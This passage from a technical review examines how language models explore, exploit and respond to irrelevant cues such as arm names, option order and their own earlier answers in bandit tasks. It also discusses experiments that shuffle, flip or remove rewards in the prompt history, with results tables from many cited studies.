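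Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, used a similar split on newer models. Each model had 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 four-letter strings, and could use each one to test a new string or repeat an earlier test. Exploration loss is how far the best string it measured falls short of the best one available. Selection loss is how far its final pick falls short of the best string it measured.

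On an artificial set of strings, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94% of their measurements on strings they had already measured. Their exploration losses were between 0.94 and 1.04, compared with 0.67 for a simple scripted strategy, but they chose almost perfectly among the strings they had measured. Exploration was also the main source of loss for GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated only 14% of its measurements, but it often picked a string after a single lucky reading, so its selection loss was 0.38, compared with 0.23 for the scripted strategy.

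Karim and Keon then tested whether the models repeated strings because they kept poor track of their results. They gave the three models that repeated most a table of averages, standard errors and numbers of readings, which changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. A list of ten promising untried strings reduced the share sharply, but a simple statistical model had ranked the list, so it also supplied some of the calculation. When they let a fixed rule choose the winner from Gemini 3.1 Pro's own readings, the result barely improved. Replacing the model's last round with repeat tests recovered about 23% of the selection loss. The model therefore mostly lacked data rather than misreading the data it had. Letting a fixed rule make the final choice is an easy way to check for miscalculation in any online run.

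Differences between runs also help identify the cause of wrong choices. Agents in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) repeatedly chose which of two other agents to give a job to. Across 30 runs of 50 rounds, they tended to settle on one agent within the first few rounds, and so picked the better one either almost always or almost never in a given run. *Failing to Explore* (2026) describes similar early commitment in search tasks. A model that follows the lamp should behave much more consistently across runs, since the lamp is equally misleading in all of them.

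### Trained agents that explore less

Training on bandit tasks can raise the score without fixing this problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, some on worked examples of UCB and others by reinforcement learning. One 7B agent, rewarded for each choice that matched UCB's, chose the best arm 85.7% of the time over 300 rounds, against 80.6% for UCB. But in 9.4% of its runs it never chose the best arm after round 150, compared with 4.7% for UCB and none for the untrained model. With 64 runs each, that is six runs against three, so the comparison with UCB is rather uncertain.

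An error in the agent's written reasoning may explain its wrong choices. UCB adds a bonus of C × √(log t / N) to an arm's average, where t is the current round, N is the number of times the learner has chosen the arm, and C is a constant. In 98% of its explanations, the agent used log(N + 1) instead of log t. With C = 0.5, the UCB bonus for an arm tried twice grows from 0.70 at round 50 to 0.84 at round 300, so UCB eventually returns to it. The agent's bonus stays at 0.37 until it tries the arm again, so an unlucky start can permanently rule out the best arm.

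Chen and colleagues also found calculation errors. An agent that had learned from worked examples with rewards of 0 and 1 did badly when some rewards were negative. It often miscalculated the UCB values and then disregarded its own results. The agent had learned something specific to the old task, as a low score on the new one might suggest, but its trouble was with negative numbers, not a misleading cue.

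### When a numerical method is enough

Running a standard bandit algorithm on the same task shows how much of the difficulty comes from the task itself, and may also show that a language model is unnecessary. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) propose a two-step diagnostic in *When Do We Need LLMs?*. The experimenter first asks whether the reward depends on a judgement about the meaning of a text. If it clearly does, they advise using a language model, and if it depends only on numbers or structure, a numerical method should be enough. In doubtful cases, the experimenter converts the text to embeddings (lists of numbers) and runs LinUCB, a version of UCB that fits a linear rule for each arm. If LinUCB comes close to the language model's accuracy with fairly short embeddings, the language model isn't worth its cost.

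Their results mostly fit this advice. When the reward was a linear function of numbers, LinUCB had a regret of 36.6, against 190.0 for a language model that chose arms directly and 256.2 for random choice. When a language model instead predicted each arm's reward repeatedly and a formula chose the arm, the regret fell to 54.2. When the reward depended on features extracted from text, the best method used a language model and had a regret of 2.6, against 10.2 for LinUCB. On two of the three non-linear numerical rewards, a method with a language model had the lowest average regret, but a numerical method came within 5% of it both times. Berdica and colleagues used small models from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

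For the lamp example, the diagnostic clearly favours a numerical method, because no language model is needed to work out that the number matters and the lamp does not. An experimenter who wants to study the language model can still benefit from running a regression on the same history. If the regression also gives the lamp a large weight, the history probably had too few conflict rounds to test the model.

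## Which irrelevant cues sway models in bandit tasks?

Arm names are the irrelevant cue with the largest measured effect on language models in bandit tasks. A language model receives these names as input, unlike a numerical method such as UCB. Models can also respond to how often an arm appears in the history, its most recent reward, and its position in the prompt.

### The names of the arms

*Semantic Bandits* uses a task with three arms, whose mean rewards are 75, 50 and 25. The experimenters kept the rewards fixed and changed the arms' names. Some names stated a rank, such as "Highest Reward". Others were adjectives (phenomenal, typical, repulsive) or names that people could rank from everyday knowledge, such as Productive Grassland, Rocky Hills and Arid Desert for three fields. As a control, they used random strings such as f4tjo5. In the helpful version, the best arm had the best-sounding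 name. In the misleading version, they swapped the names of the best and worst arms.

The experiments tested OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in three scenarios: a plain bandit, a farmer choosing a field, and a website recommending clothes to a user whose climate and tastes the prompt described. Each condition had ten runs of ten turns. The prompt gave each arm's average reward and number of plays, and the order of the arms was randomized for each run. In the main comparison, the rewards had no noise, so a single try revealed an arm's value.

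The table gives regret as a share of the largest possible regret, so 0 means choosing the best arm every time and 1 means choosing the worst. UCB1, a standard version of UCB, scores 0.15. This is the regret from trying each arm once and then staying with the best, (25 + 50) / (10 × 50). A lower score requires a lucky or well-informed first guess.

| Model | Names | Plain bandit, helpful / misleading | Farm, helpful / misleading | Clothing, helpful / misleading |
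|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Rank | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.03 / 0.71 | 0.01 / 0.90 |
| | Everyday knowledge | not tested | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.04 / 0.86 |
| | Adjectives | 0.09 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.29 | 0.10 / 0.34 |
| | Random strings | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Rank | 0.04 / 0.79 | 0.03 / 0.91 | 0.00 / 1.00 |
| | Everyday knowledge | not tested | 0.01 / 0.97 | 0.07 / 0.91 |
| | Adjectives | 0.28 / 0.51 | 0.43 / 0.55 | 0.10 / 0.90 |
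| | Random strings | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Rank | 0.13 / 0.27 | 0.15 / 0.17 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| | Everyday knowledge | not tested | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.07 / 0.56 |
| | Adjectives | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| | Random strings | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A model that chose only by the rank names would score 0 in the helpful version and 1 in the misleading one. OLMo did exactly this in the clothing scenario, where it tried a single arm in every run, and Qwen came close in the plain bandit. With random strings as names, Qwen tried all three arms in every run and did about as well as UCB1, so it could explore when the names didn't rank the arms.

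OLMo explored too little even with random strings, so names don't explain all of its regret. The difference between the two versions measures the names' effect better, because a general reluctance to explore should affect both. For OLMo with adjectives in the farm scenario, that difference is only 0.12, although both scores are poor.

Names had little effect on Gemini, except in the clothing scenario with everyday names. But Gemini could reason at any length, while the other two models had only 150 tokens for reasoning, so its resistance to names may not be because it is a better model. The result also depended on the number of arms. With five arms instead of three, Gemini's regret under misleading rank names in the plain bandit rose from 0.27 to 0.60, and on average Gemini tried fewer than three of the five arms.

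Ten runs are enough to establish a difference as large as the one between 0.00 and 0.79, but too few to rank models whose scores are closer. In the misleading plain bandit, for example, Qwen models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 0.95, 0.49 and 0.79 with rank names, which shows no clear trend with size.

### Negative rewards and warnings

The experimenters also subtracted 100 from each mean reward, giving −25, −50 and −75. This doesn't change which arm is best or how much reward each mistake loses, but the models' choices changed a great deal. In the plain bandit, Qwen's regret fell from 0.79 to 0.17 with misleading rank names and rose from 0.00 to 0.15 with helpful ones. In the clothing scenario, OLMo's regret with misleading rank names fell from 1.00 to 0.38.

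In a separate test, *Semantic Bandits* forced the model to choose the best-sounding arm first, set that arm's reward between −2 and 2, and recorded whether the model then switched. Qwen and OLMo switched much more often after negative rewards. Gemini did so only in the clothing scenario with everyday names. The paper attributes this pattern to an expectation, learned in training, of what rewards usually look like. A simpler rule, treating every untried arm as worth zero, would have a similar effect, because the model would stay with an arm that gives 25 and leave one that gives −75.

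The sign of the rewards is therefore also an irrelevant cue, and it can hide the effect of names. If the test had used only negative rewards, rank names would have seemed to have little effect on Qwen. Everyday clothing names still had an effect, with a regret of 0.46 for Qwen and 0.27 for Gemini in the misleading version.

Warning the models about the names helped, though unevenly. One prompt warned that action names might be misleading, and another added an instruction to explore. For Qwen with rank names in the plain bandit, the difference between misleading and helpful names fell from 0.79 to about 0.4 with the warning, and to 0.08 with both the warning and the instruction. The second result is weaker evidence about names, because a model told to explore will try the badly named arms even if the names still sway it.

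For Gemini in the clothing scenario, the warning alone cut regret in the misleading version from 0.56 to 0.18. Adding the instruction raised it to 0.25. Gemini was already trying all three arms in every run, so further exploration could only reduce its reward. But the warning raised Qwen's regret from 0.28 to 0.45 with misleading field names, and from 0.16 to 0.24 with random strings in the plain bandit, where there was nothing to warn about. Some of these differences may be due to chance.

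### How a shortcut protects itself

A misleading name could affect a model's choices for ten turns even when one try reveals an arm's value. A model that picks "Highest Reward" and receives 25 has seen nothing that contradicts the name, because the other arms might give 10. It would have to try them to find out, and their names make it less likely to try them.

One of Gemini's runs in the clothing scenario shows this. The user lived in a cold climate. A flannel shirt had earned a reward of 25 and a midweight T-shirt 50, while the tank top, which would have earned 75, was untried. Gemini wrote about the need to balance exploring and exploiting, but ruled out the tank top because of the cold. On the next turn it went back to the flannel shirt, reasoning that a shirt so well suited to the climate might be better than its results indicated. It then returned to the T-shirt on the following turn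 and again rejected the tank top.

A small calculation shows when a shortcut can last. Suppose a button labelled "jackpot" pays with probability 0.4 and one labelled "dud" pays with probability 0.6. From the names, a model guesses 0.7 and 0.3, and it gives each guess the weight of ten rounds. It always presses the button with the higher estimate. After n presses of "jackpot", the estimate for that button averages

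(7 + 0.4n) / (10 + n),

which falls towards 0.4 and stays above 0.3. Unless it has very bad luck, the model never presses "dud" and loses 0.2 per round indefinitely. If its guess for "dud" had been 0.5, the estimate for "jackpot" would have dropped below that after about 20 presses, and the model would have started to learn about the better button.

If a bad name puts the model's guess for an arm below the true value of the arm it keeps choosing, the model doesn't try the badly named arm and so never corrects its guess. Experience does correct the guess when a name makes an arm look too good, because the model tries that arm.

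The timing of the losses in *Semantic Bandits* fits this account. With misleading field names, Qwen lost an average of 107.5 points in its first three turns and only 30 in the next seven. It had tried nearly every field by the end, so the names mostly delayed it. With misleading rank names in the plain bandit, it lost 147.5 points in the first three turns and 247.5 in the next seven, and it tried only 1.7 arms on average.

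An online run therefore can't show whether a model would follow the name against clear evidence, but an exploit puzzle can. If the prompt shows a reward of 75 for the tank top and the model still recommends something else, it is following the name over the rewards. If it picks the tank top, the name had only kept it from trying that item in the online run.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* has related evidence from tasks where names weren't the problem. With 10 arms and 50 rounds, Gemma 2 27B tried only about 65% of the arms. When the experimenters made it try every arm once at the start, it came close to UCB. The paper also tested whether the model acts on its own UCB calculations. When the calculation was correct, the model chose the best arm it had already tried 58% of the time and the arm the calculation favoured 21% of the time. In one printed example, it gave the untried buttons an infinite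 value, as UCB requires, but then pressed one it had already tried.

### When a useful prior becomes a mistake

Names usually carry information, and using it may be the whole reason to choose a language model over a numerical method. *Semantic Bandits* makes this point and cites work by Monea and colleagues in which models learned more slowly without meaningful labels. With helpful rank names, Qwen's regret is 0.00, compared with 0.15 for UCB1, because UCB1 has to try the arms to learn what Qwen can read from the names.

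Whether it is sensible to rely on names depends on how often they are right and how long the task lasts. Suppose the best-sounding name belongs to the best arm in a share p of tasks and to the worst arm in the others. Always following the name then gives an average regret of 1 − p on the scale above. Trying each arm once costs 1.5 / T over T turns. Following the name is better if

p > 1 − 1.5 / T,

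which means more than 85% of the time for ten turns, but more than 98.5% for a hundred. A model might reasonably assume that a farm's "Arid Desert" is a bad field nine times out of ten. It should still test that assumption if it has a hundred seasons to plant.

The name is a spurious cue in all of these tasks, but choosing by name isn't always a mistake, because in the first round the model has no other information. Going back to the flannel shirt after it has given half the reward of the T-shirt is much harder to defend, particularly when the rewards have no noise, although the prompt described them as random.

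A rank name such as "Lowest Reward" is almost a description of the arm's reward, so a model swayed by one is following a false hint in the prompt more than showing a bias from its training. The adjectives and everyday names are therefore better evidence of associations that models bring to a task, even though their effects were often smaller.

### Repetition in the history

A model that keeps choosing one arm fills its history with that arm, and this repetition may itself become a cue. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* tested this on three sizes of Gemma 2, with 10 coloured buttons. It generated histories of 2 to 10 random choices, then repeated the last choice up to 100 more times. For each history, it measured the probability the model gave each button.

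They sorted the model's choices into three kinds:

- A greedy choice is the arm with the highest average reward among those already tried.
- A frequent choice is the arm that occurs most often in the history.
- Any remaining choice counts as "other", including every arm not yet tried.

Choosing an arm that was both greedy and frequent counted as a greedy choice. So whenever a choice counted as frequent, another arm in the history had a better average.

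The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, made the frequent choice 96% of the time and became more confident in it as repetitions increased. The 27-billion-parameter model made it only 14% of the time and mostly chose greedily. Greater size seems to have removed most of this bias, but not the tendency to explore too little.

The test doesn't distinguish a model that copies its latest choice from one that counts how often each arm appears, because the repeated rounds always come last and the most frequent arm is therefore also the most recent. Moving the repeated rounds to the start of the history would separate the two explanations.

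The other weakness is that the frequent arm may sometimes be the better choice. In the medium-noise task, the true means lie between 0 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. After a single reward of 2.0, a learner that knew this should raise its estimate for an arm only from 0.50 to about 0.62. It should then prefer an arm with a hundred rewards averaging 0.65, yet that choice would count as frequency bias. This can't plausibly explain 96% of choices, but it may explain some of the 14%.

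Reinforcement learning reduced the bias in the smallest model. The experimenters trained it to reason in writing before each choice, using the rewards from the arms it chose as the training signal. For histories with up to ten repetitions, frequent choices fell from 70% to 35%, while "other" choices, of arms that were neither the most frequent nor the best so far, rose from 8% to 35%. Greedy choices must therefore have risen only from about 22% to 30%. The larger rise in "other" choices is welcome if the model was exploring, but it doesn't show that the model had learned to follow the rewards. In ordinary runs, the trained model tried more arms, with coverage up by 12 percentage points. After many repetitions, it still tended to pick the frequent arm.

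During training, an extra reward of 1 for choosing an untried arm raised the share of arms tried from 50% to 70% and lowered regret. The experimenters also tested a prompt that randomly reassigned the button names before every choice and translated the answer back, partly to check that the biases didn't come only from a preference for particular words. An online experiment can do the same to stop a preference for "blue" from building up over a run.

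### The latest reward

Some models mostly choose whichever option gave the higher reward in the last round. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose between two options 100 times. After each choice, the models saw the rewards from both options, so they didn't need to explore.

Averaged over four tasks, the models chose the option that had paid more in the previous round between 78% and 91% of the time, depending on the model and the format of the history. People did so 67% of the time. In the most revealing task, one option paid 6 and the other paid 9, but only one of them, chosen at random, paid in each round. The second option is better on average, at 4.5 against 3. When the history came as a conversation, both models always picked whichever option had just paid, so they chose the better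 option only about half the time, which earns about 3.75 per round.

The last round's winner doesn't help predict the next round in this task, so it is a spurious cue. Poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain why a model would match the last winner every time, because trouble with averaging would cause errors in both directions. The prompt format made some difference. When each new prompt included a complete record of past rounds, Gemini matched the last winner 88% of the time and picked the better option in 61% of rounds.

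In another task, the two options paid in the same rounds, 8 for one and 6 for the other. Given the complete record, Gemini chose the better option 96% of the time. The task can't show whether Gemini learned which option paid more on average or just followed the last round, because whenever the options paid, the one that paid more also had the higher average.

Both models are small and date from 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. The test is easy to repeat by reordering the rounds in a fixed history so that a different option wins the last one. This leaves each option's average reward unchanged, so the model's choice should also stay the same if reward rates are constant.

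### The first option in the list

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model to choose between Planet X and Planet Y. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning. Each condition had 200 runs of 100 choices. In one condition, each planet had gold 25% of the time.

The model's first choice was almost always planet X, which the prompt listed first. After that, the model settled on one planet in most runs. At the least random sampling setting, it chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. The planets were equally good, so this preference didn't lower total reward and couldn't be detected from it.

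Wang and colleagues describe this as a small positional preference that grows into a stubborn one, but their averages suggest position was only part of the cause. At one setting, DeepSeek chose X and Y equally often across all runs but strongly favoured one of them in most individual runs. Because of the listing order, it nearly always began with X, so early luck must have moved about half of the runs to Y. The first few rewards probably determined which option it favoured in each run.

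In the other condition, planet X gave a reward 75% of the time and planet Y 25% of the time. At the least random setting, the models chose X in 95% to 98% of rounds. But X was also listed first, so the preference and the rewards both favored X. Listing the better planet second would have set the preference against the rewards. The models may also have preferred the letter X rather than the first position, and only swapping the order while keeping the letters would show which.

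Horowitz and Plonsky noticed a similar bias towards the first option, mainly in the GPT model, and balanced the order across runs. Balancing stops position from favouring one arm in the averages but doesn't remove the bias from any single run, so an experimenter still has to ask again with the order reversed to learn how a model chose in a particular case.

### Habits from earlier answers

Models can also pick up a habit from examples unrelated to reward rates. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, showed models a series of two-option questions whose correct answer was always A, followed by one whose answer was B. With 25 examples, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on maths questions was 6%, compared with 36% when the examples had mixed answers. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must have been answering A nearly every time. Accuracy fell less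 in larger models, on average, but a small Qwen model did slightly better on the maths questions after all-A examples than after mixed ones.

In longer tasks, a model can imitate its own earlier answers as if they were examples. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, compared ways of managing the history in eight environments, including mazes, games and web shopping. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with the complete history and 68.9 when they let the history grow to twelve rounds and then cut it back to the latest one. GPT-4o-mini improved from 64.6 to 71.1. Adding a summary of the deleted rounds didn't help either model further, which supports their view that the benefit came from removing old responses the model would have imitated.

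Deleting rounds is riskier in a bandit task because rewards are noisy, which makes old rounds useful. Another way to check for imitation is to give the model a fixed history that lists every arm's reward in each round without marking any arm as the model's own choice, so it has no past behaviour to copy.

### When the best arm changes

A habit can also begin as a correct response to the rewards and later become a mistake. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained on human choices in psychology experiments, on two arms whose reward rates swapped halfway through. After the swap, the arm that had been better gave a reward 20% of the time and the other 80%. Centaur shifted only weakly to the newly better arm on average, and in some runs it didn't shift at all.

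Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, ran a similar test on newer models working as agents. The agents had three groups of tools for scheduling tasks. All three groups did the same job and had neutral descriptions, but only one worked reliably at a time. The reliable group changed without notice during a 90-turn run. Ye also continued copies of the same run without the change, so any difference in behaviour came from the change.

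The models did worst when a group that had never worked before became the reliable one. In the first such period, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite called nothing from the reliable group on 57% of turns, compared with 17% when the reliable group had worked before. GPT-5.5 missed the reliable group on only 13% of turns, but it kept that figure low by calling several groups at once, which an ordinary bandit task wouldn't allow. It may have hedged without working out which group was reliable.

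Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had most recently succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. The main score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the reliable group in the periods after each change, so a perfect score is 1. With the instruction, it rose from 0.14 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.38 to 0.74 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but by 0.07 or less for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro could evidently use evidence of failure once they had a rule for doing so.

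Following the latest result is much the same rule that served the models badly in Horowitz and Plonsky's task, where the last winner didn't help predict the next. It is a shortcut if reward rates are fixed, but may be close to the intended rule if they can change without notice. If the prompt doesn't specify which is the case, the model has to work it out from the history.

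## What happens when the rewards in the history are shuffled, flipped or removed?

If a model chooses by the names of the buttons, or by how often each one appears, changing the rewards in the history should not change its choice. An experimenter can test this by editing the rewards and leaving the rest of the prompt alone. Shuffling, flipping and removing the rewards disrupt different information in the history, and the results of experiments that used these edits seem to conflict.

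### What each edit keeps and breaks

Here are six rounds of the two-button task, without the lamp. Each pair gives blue's reward and then green's.

| Round | Number | Original | Reordered within each button | Exchanged between buttons | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | low | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | high | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | low | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
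| 5 | low | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 6 | high | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Total | all | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Total | high | 3, 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Total | low | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |

Reordering each button's rewards doesn't change its average. If the prompt leaves out the number, this edit tests for order effects, such as following the latest reward, just as reordering whole rounds does.

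When the prompt includes the number, the same reordering breaks the link between number and reward. Green is better for low numbers in the original history, but blue is better for both low and high numbers after the reordering, so a model that had learned the link should switch to blue for low numbers. To test for order effects when rounds have features, the experimenter has to move whole rounds so that each number keeps its rewards.

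Random reordering doesn't always break the link in a short history. If the experimenter reorders each button's six rewards at random, green still leads for low numbers in 4% of cases and the buttons tie in another 24%, so it is worth checking each reordered history before using it.

Exchanging the rewards between the buttons reverses which one is better. Flipping turns every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1. It gives the same totals here because exactly half of the rewards are 1s, but in other tasks it also changes the overall reward rate. If the buttons give a reward 30% and 10% of the time, exchanging makes the rates 10% and 30%, while flipping makes them 70% and 90%. Exchanging is the cleaner test because the overall reward rate can itself affect a model's choices.

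Removing the rewards should leave the model with no way to tell which button is better, provided the choices in the history don't also reveal it. If the history came from a learner that could see the rewards, that learner probably chose the better button more often, so a model could do well by copying the most frequent choice. Histories of random choices avoid this problem.

Exchanged rewards also make a more sensitive test than random ones. Suppose a model follows the rewards in a share r of its choices and otherwise presses a button regardless of them, blue in a share b of all choices. When blue has the higher rewards, its rates of pressing blue are

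- original rewards: r + b
- random rewards: r/2 + b, because blue leads half the time
- exchanged rewards: b

Exchanging the rewards therefore changes the choices by r, twice as much as randomising them does. The number of queries needed to detect a change is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its size, so exchanging them takes about a quarter as many queries as randomising them.

Shuffling, flipping or removing the rewards doesn't show which feature the model follows. A model that had learned from the rewards to follow the lamp would reverse its choices after a flip, and so would one that had learned to follow the number. Telling these two models apart requires editing the features.

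### Earlier tests with labels

Researchers first used such controls on labelled examples. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six models 16 examples of a task, such as judging the sentiment of a text, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. They tested each model with two ways of obtaining an answer. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, and by an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

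When the labels were always wrong, the examples kept at least 92% of their benefit in three of four comparisons, but in the fourth, performance fell by nearly 10 points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated ones usually lowered performance more, by between 3 and 16 points. The models could already judge sentiment, so the examples seem to have helped mainly by showing them the kind of text, the available labels and the format.

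However, random labels are a weak test of whether a model can learn from labels. In a task with two labels, half of them are correct by chance, so they give the model no reason to abandon the rule it already knows. Flipping every label is a stronger test because the examples then consistently support the opposite rule.

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this test with 16 examples per label. They still graded answers by the original labels, so a score below 50% means the model followed the flipped ones. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The original GPT-3 models fell only to chance, and smaller models often changed little. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but the versions trained to follow instructions never fell below chance.

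Wei and colleagues also replaced meaningful labels with "foo" and "bar". Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost much more. The model has to learn what these labels mean from the examples, but they don't contradict anything it already knows. Arbitrary button names in a bandit task work similarly.

Results for small models are still mixed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B classified film reviews with 92.5% accuracy after eight examples with correct labels and 47.4% after eight with flipped labels, so about half of its answers followed the flipped labels. The paper's main measure, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is uninformative because it counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which is impossible.

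*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) likewise found that learning from the prompt alone worked badly with flipped labels. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models, including some with little more than a billion parameters, improved on flipped tasks when graded by the flipped labels. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* found that a model learned to follow flipped sentiment labels, but needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona. Eight examples may therefore be too few for a model to learn flipped labels.

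### Learning from right and wrong answers

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) turns text classification into a contextual bandit. In the Banking77 task, the model reads a customer's message to a bank and must name the customer's intent, which is one of 77 labels. CLINC150 is a similar task with 150 labels. The model gets no list of the labels, and the only feedback is whether each answer was correct. The prompt for the next message includes the past rounds and their feedback.

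They compared prompts containing all the past rounds that fit with prompts containing a random tenth of them. They also changed the feedback, or kept only rounds with a certain result. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's percentage accuracy before and after 10,000 rounds.

| Past rounds in the prompt | Banking77, all | Banking77, a tenth | CLINC150, all | CLINC150, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 15–16 | 17 | 9 | 25 |
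| Correct answers only | 65 | 66 | 84 | 81 |
| All answers, true feedback | 18 | 46 | 17 | 58 |
| All answers, inverted feedback | 10 | 28 | 10 | 45 |
| All answers, no feedback | 3 | 31 | 6 | 39 |
| Wrong answers only | 6 | 21 | 8 | 21 |

Monea and colleagues write that the model made "negligible gains" over its starting accuracy when the rewards were removed or inverted, and conclude that the rewards drive the learning. This holds for prompts that include all past rounds. But when the prompt included a random tenth of the rounds, accuracy rose by 14 points on both tasks without any feedback, nearly half of the gain the same method made with true feedback. On CLINC150, inverted feedback gave a better result than no feedback.

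Removing the model's wrong answers from the prompt made the largest difference, and the model learned well from a full history only when the experimenters did this. When the prompt contained all past rounds with true feedback, the model hardly learned. The feedback still had some effect, since accuracy fell to 3% and 6% without it, perhaps because the model imitated its own mistakes.

After this filtering, every round in the prompt is a correct example, so the model may not need the feedback. Deleting the feedback from the filtered prompt would test this. Monea and colleagues point out that the task still differs from ordinary learning from examples, because the model must find the correct answers itself.

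The filter removes little information in these tasks because, with 77 labels, a correct answer identifies the right label, while a wrong answer rules out only one. In the two-button example, a reward and a missing reward are equally strong evidence, so removing the failures could mislead the model. If it has pressed a button with a 40% reward rate 80 times and one with a 60% rate 20 times, the filtered history would contain about 32 successes for the worse button and 12 for the better one, and would omit about 56 failures.

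The original labels also help the model to guess, because a label such as "calendar update" suggests which messages belong to it. Monea and colleagues therefore ran the tasks again with abstract labels such as "label5". With all past correct answers in the prompt, Llama's accuracy rose from 2.0% to 45.4% on Banking77 and from 0.8% to 27.6% on CLINC150. Without rewards, they saw no improvement.

No learner could have improved in that last case, because nothing in the prompt indicated which label was right. Rewards were necessary for learning abstract labels, but showing them to the model was not enough. With the full history and true feedback, Llama had the information it needed but still finished at 1.8% on Banking77 and 0% on CLINC150.

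### Repeated attempts at the same task

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* that models improved almost as much with false rewards as with true ones. The models tried the same task repeatedly, with their earlier attempts and rewards in the prompt. Some tasks were programming problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes. Others came from ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments.

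In the main experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B made up to 50 attempts at each programming problem and 10 at each ScienceWorld task. The rewards in the prompt were true, flipped, random or absent. All four versions did clearly better than independent attempts with no history. Flipped rewards gave slightly worse results than true ones on the programming problems, while random and absent rewards gave about the same results as true ones.

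The final scores don't rule out a moderate effect of reward. On HumanEval+, the share of tests passed was 3.7 percentage points higher with true rewards than with none (95% confidence interval −5.6 to 13.0). On MBPP+, it was 2.8 points higher with true rewards than with random ones (interval −4.2 to 9.8). Kwon and colleagues give no interval for the comparison between true and flipped rewards, where an effect should be easiest to detect.

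In these runs, the model produced the attempts as it went along, so the attempts in the prompt differed between conditions. Kwon and colleagues also drew five attempts at each problem in advance and changed only their rewards. They tested six models on 30 problems from each programming collection, which gave 360 problem-model pairs. A pair counted as reward-sensitive if its score was higher with true rewards than with random rewards, with flipped rewards and with no past attempts.

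Only 14 pairs (3.9%) were reward-sensitive. Another 133 were "reward-agnostic", meaning the past attempts helped but true rewards did not give a higher score than both false versions. In the remaining 213, the attempts with true rewards didn't help at all.

The 3.9% is a poor estimate of how often rewards matter, because ties count as reward-agnostic. A pair can't be reward-sensitive if the model solves the problem every time under all three reward conditions. A rough calculation suggests that ties were common. If rewards had no effect and there were no ties, true rewards would come first by chance in at least a third of the 147 pairs where the attempts helped, or about 49. They came first in only 14. Harm from true rewards could also explain the shortfall, but ties seem much more likely.

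The same classification gave a different result when the attempts accumulated, with half of the improvement on MBPP+ counted as reward-sensitive. That is more than the third expected from luck, but with 40 problems it isn't strong evidence for an effect.

### How often the model repeats an attempt

Kwon and colleagues also measured whether a reward makes Qwen-3.5-9B more likely to repeat the attempt that earned it. Each prompt contained ten attempts at a programming problem. For the attempt with the lowest reward and the one with the highest, they calculated

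log P(attempt | prompt with it) − log P(attempt | same prompt without it),

averaged over the tokens of the attempt. A positive value means that showing the attempt makes the model more likely to write it again. They also generated 500 programs per condition and counted how many had the same structure as the attempt.

| Condition | Worst attempt: change in log probability | Worst attempt: repeated | Best attempt: change in log probability | Best attempt: repeated |
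|---|---|---|---|---|
| No past attempts | – | 0.7% | – | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 0.416 | 3.1% | 0.162 | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 0.360 | 2.5% | 0.173 | 3.0% |
| That attempt's reward flipped | 0.474 | 3.0% | 0.145 | 1.6% |

All the differences between true and flipped rewards have the expected sign, so the model did use the rewards to some extent. Adding a reward changed the log probability by at most 0.058 compared with showing none, which is about 14% of the effect of showing the worst attempt (0.416). Kwon and colleagues conclude that imitation matters far more than reward.

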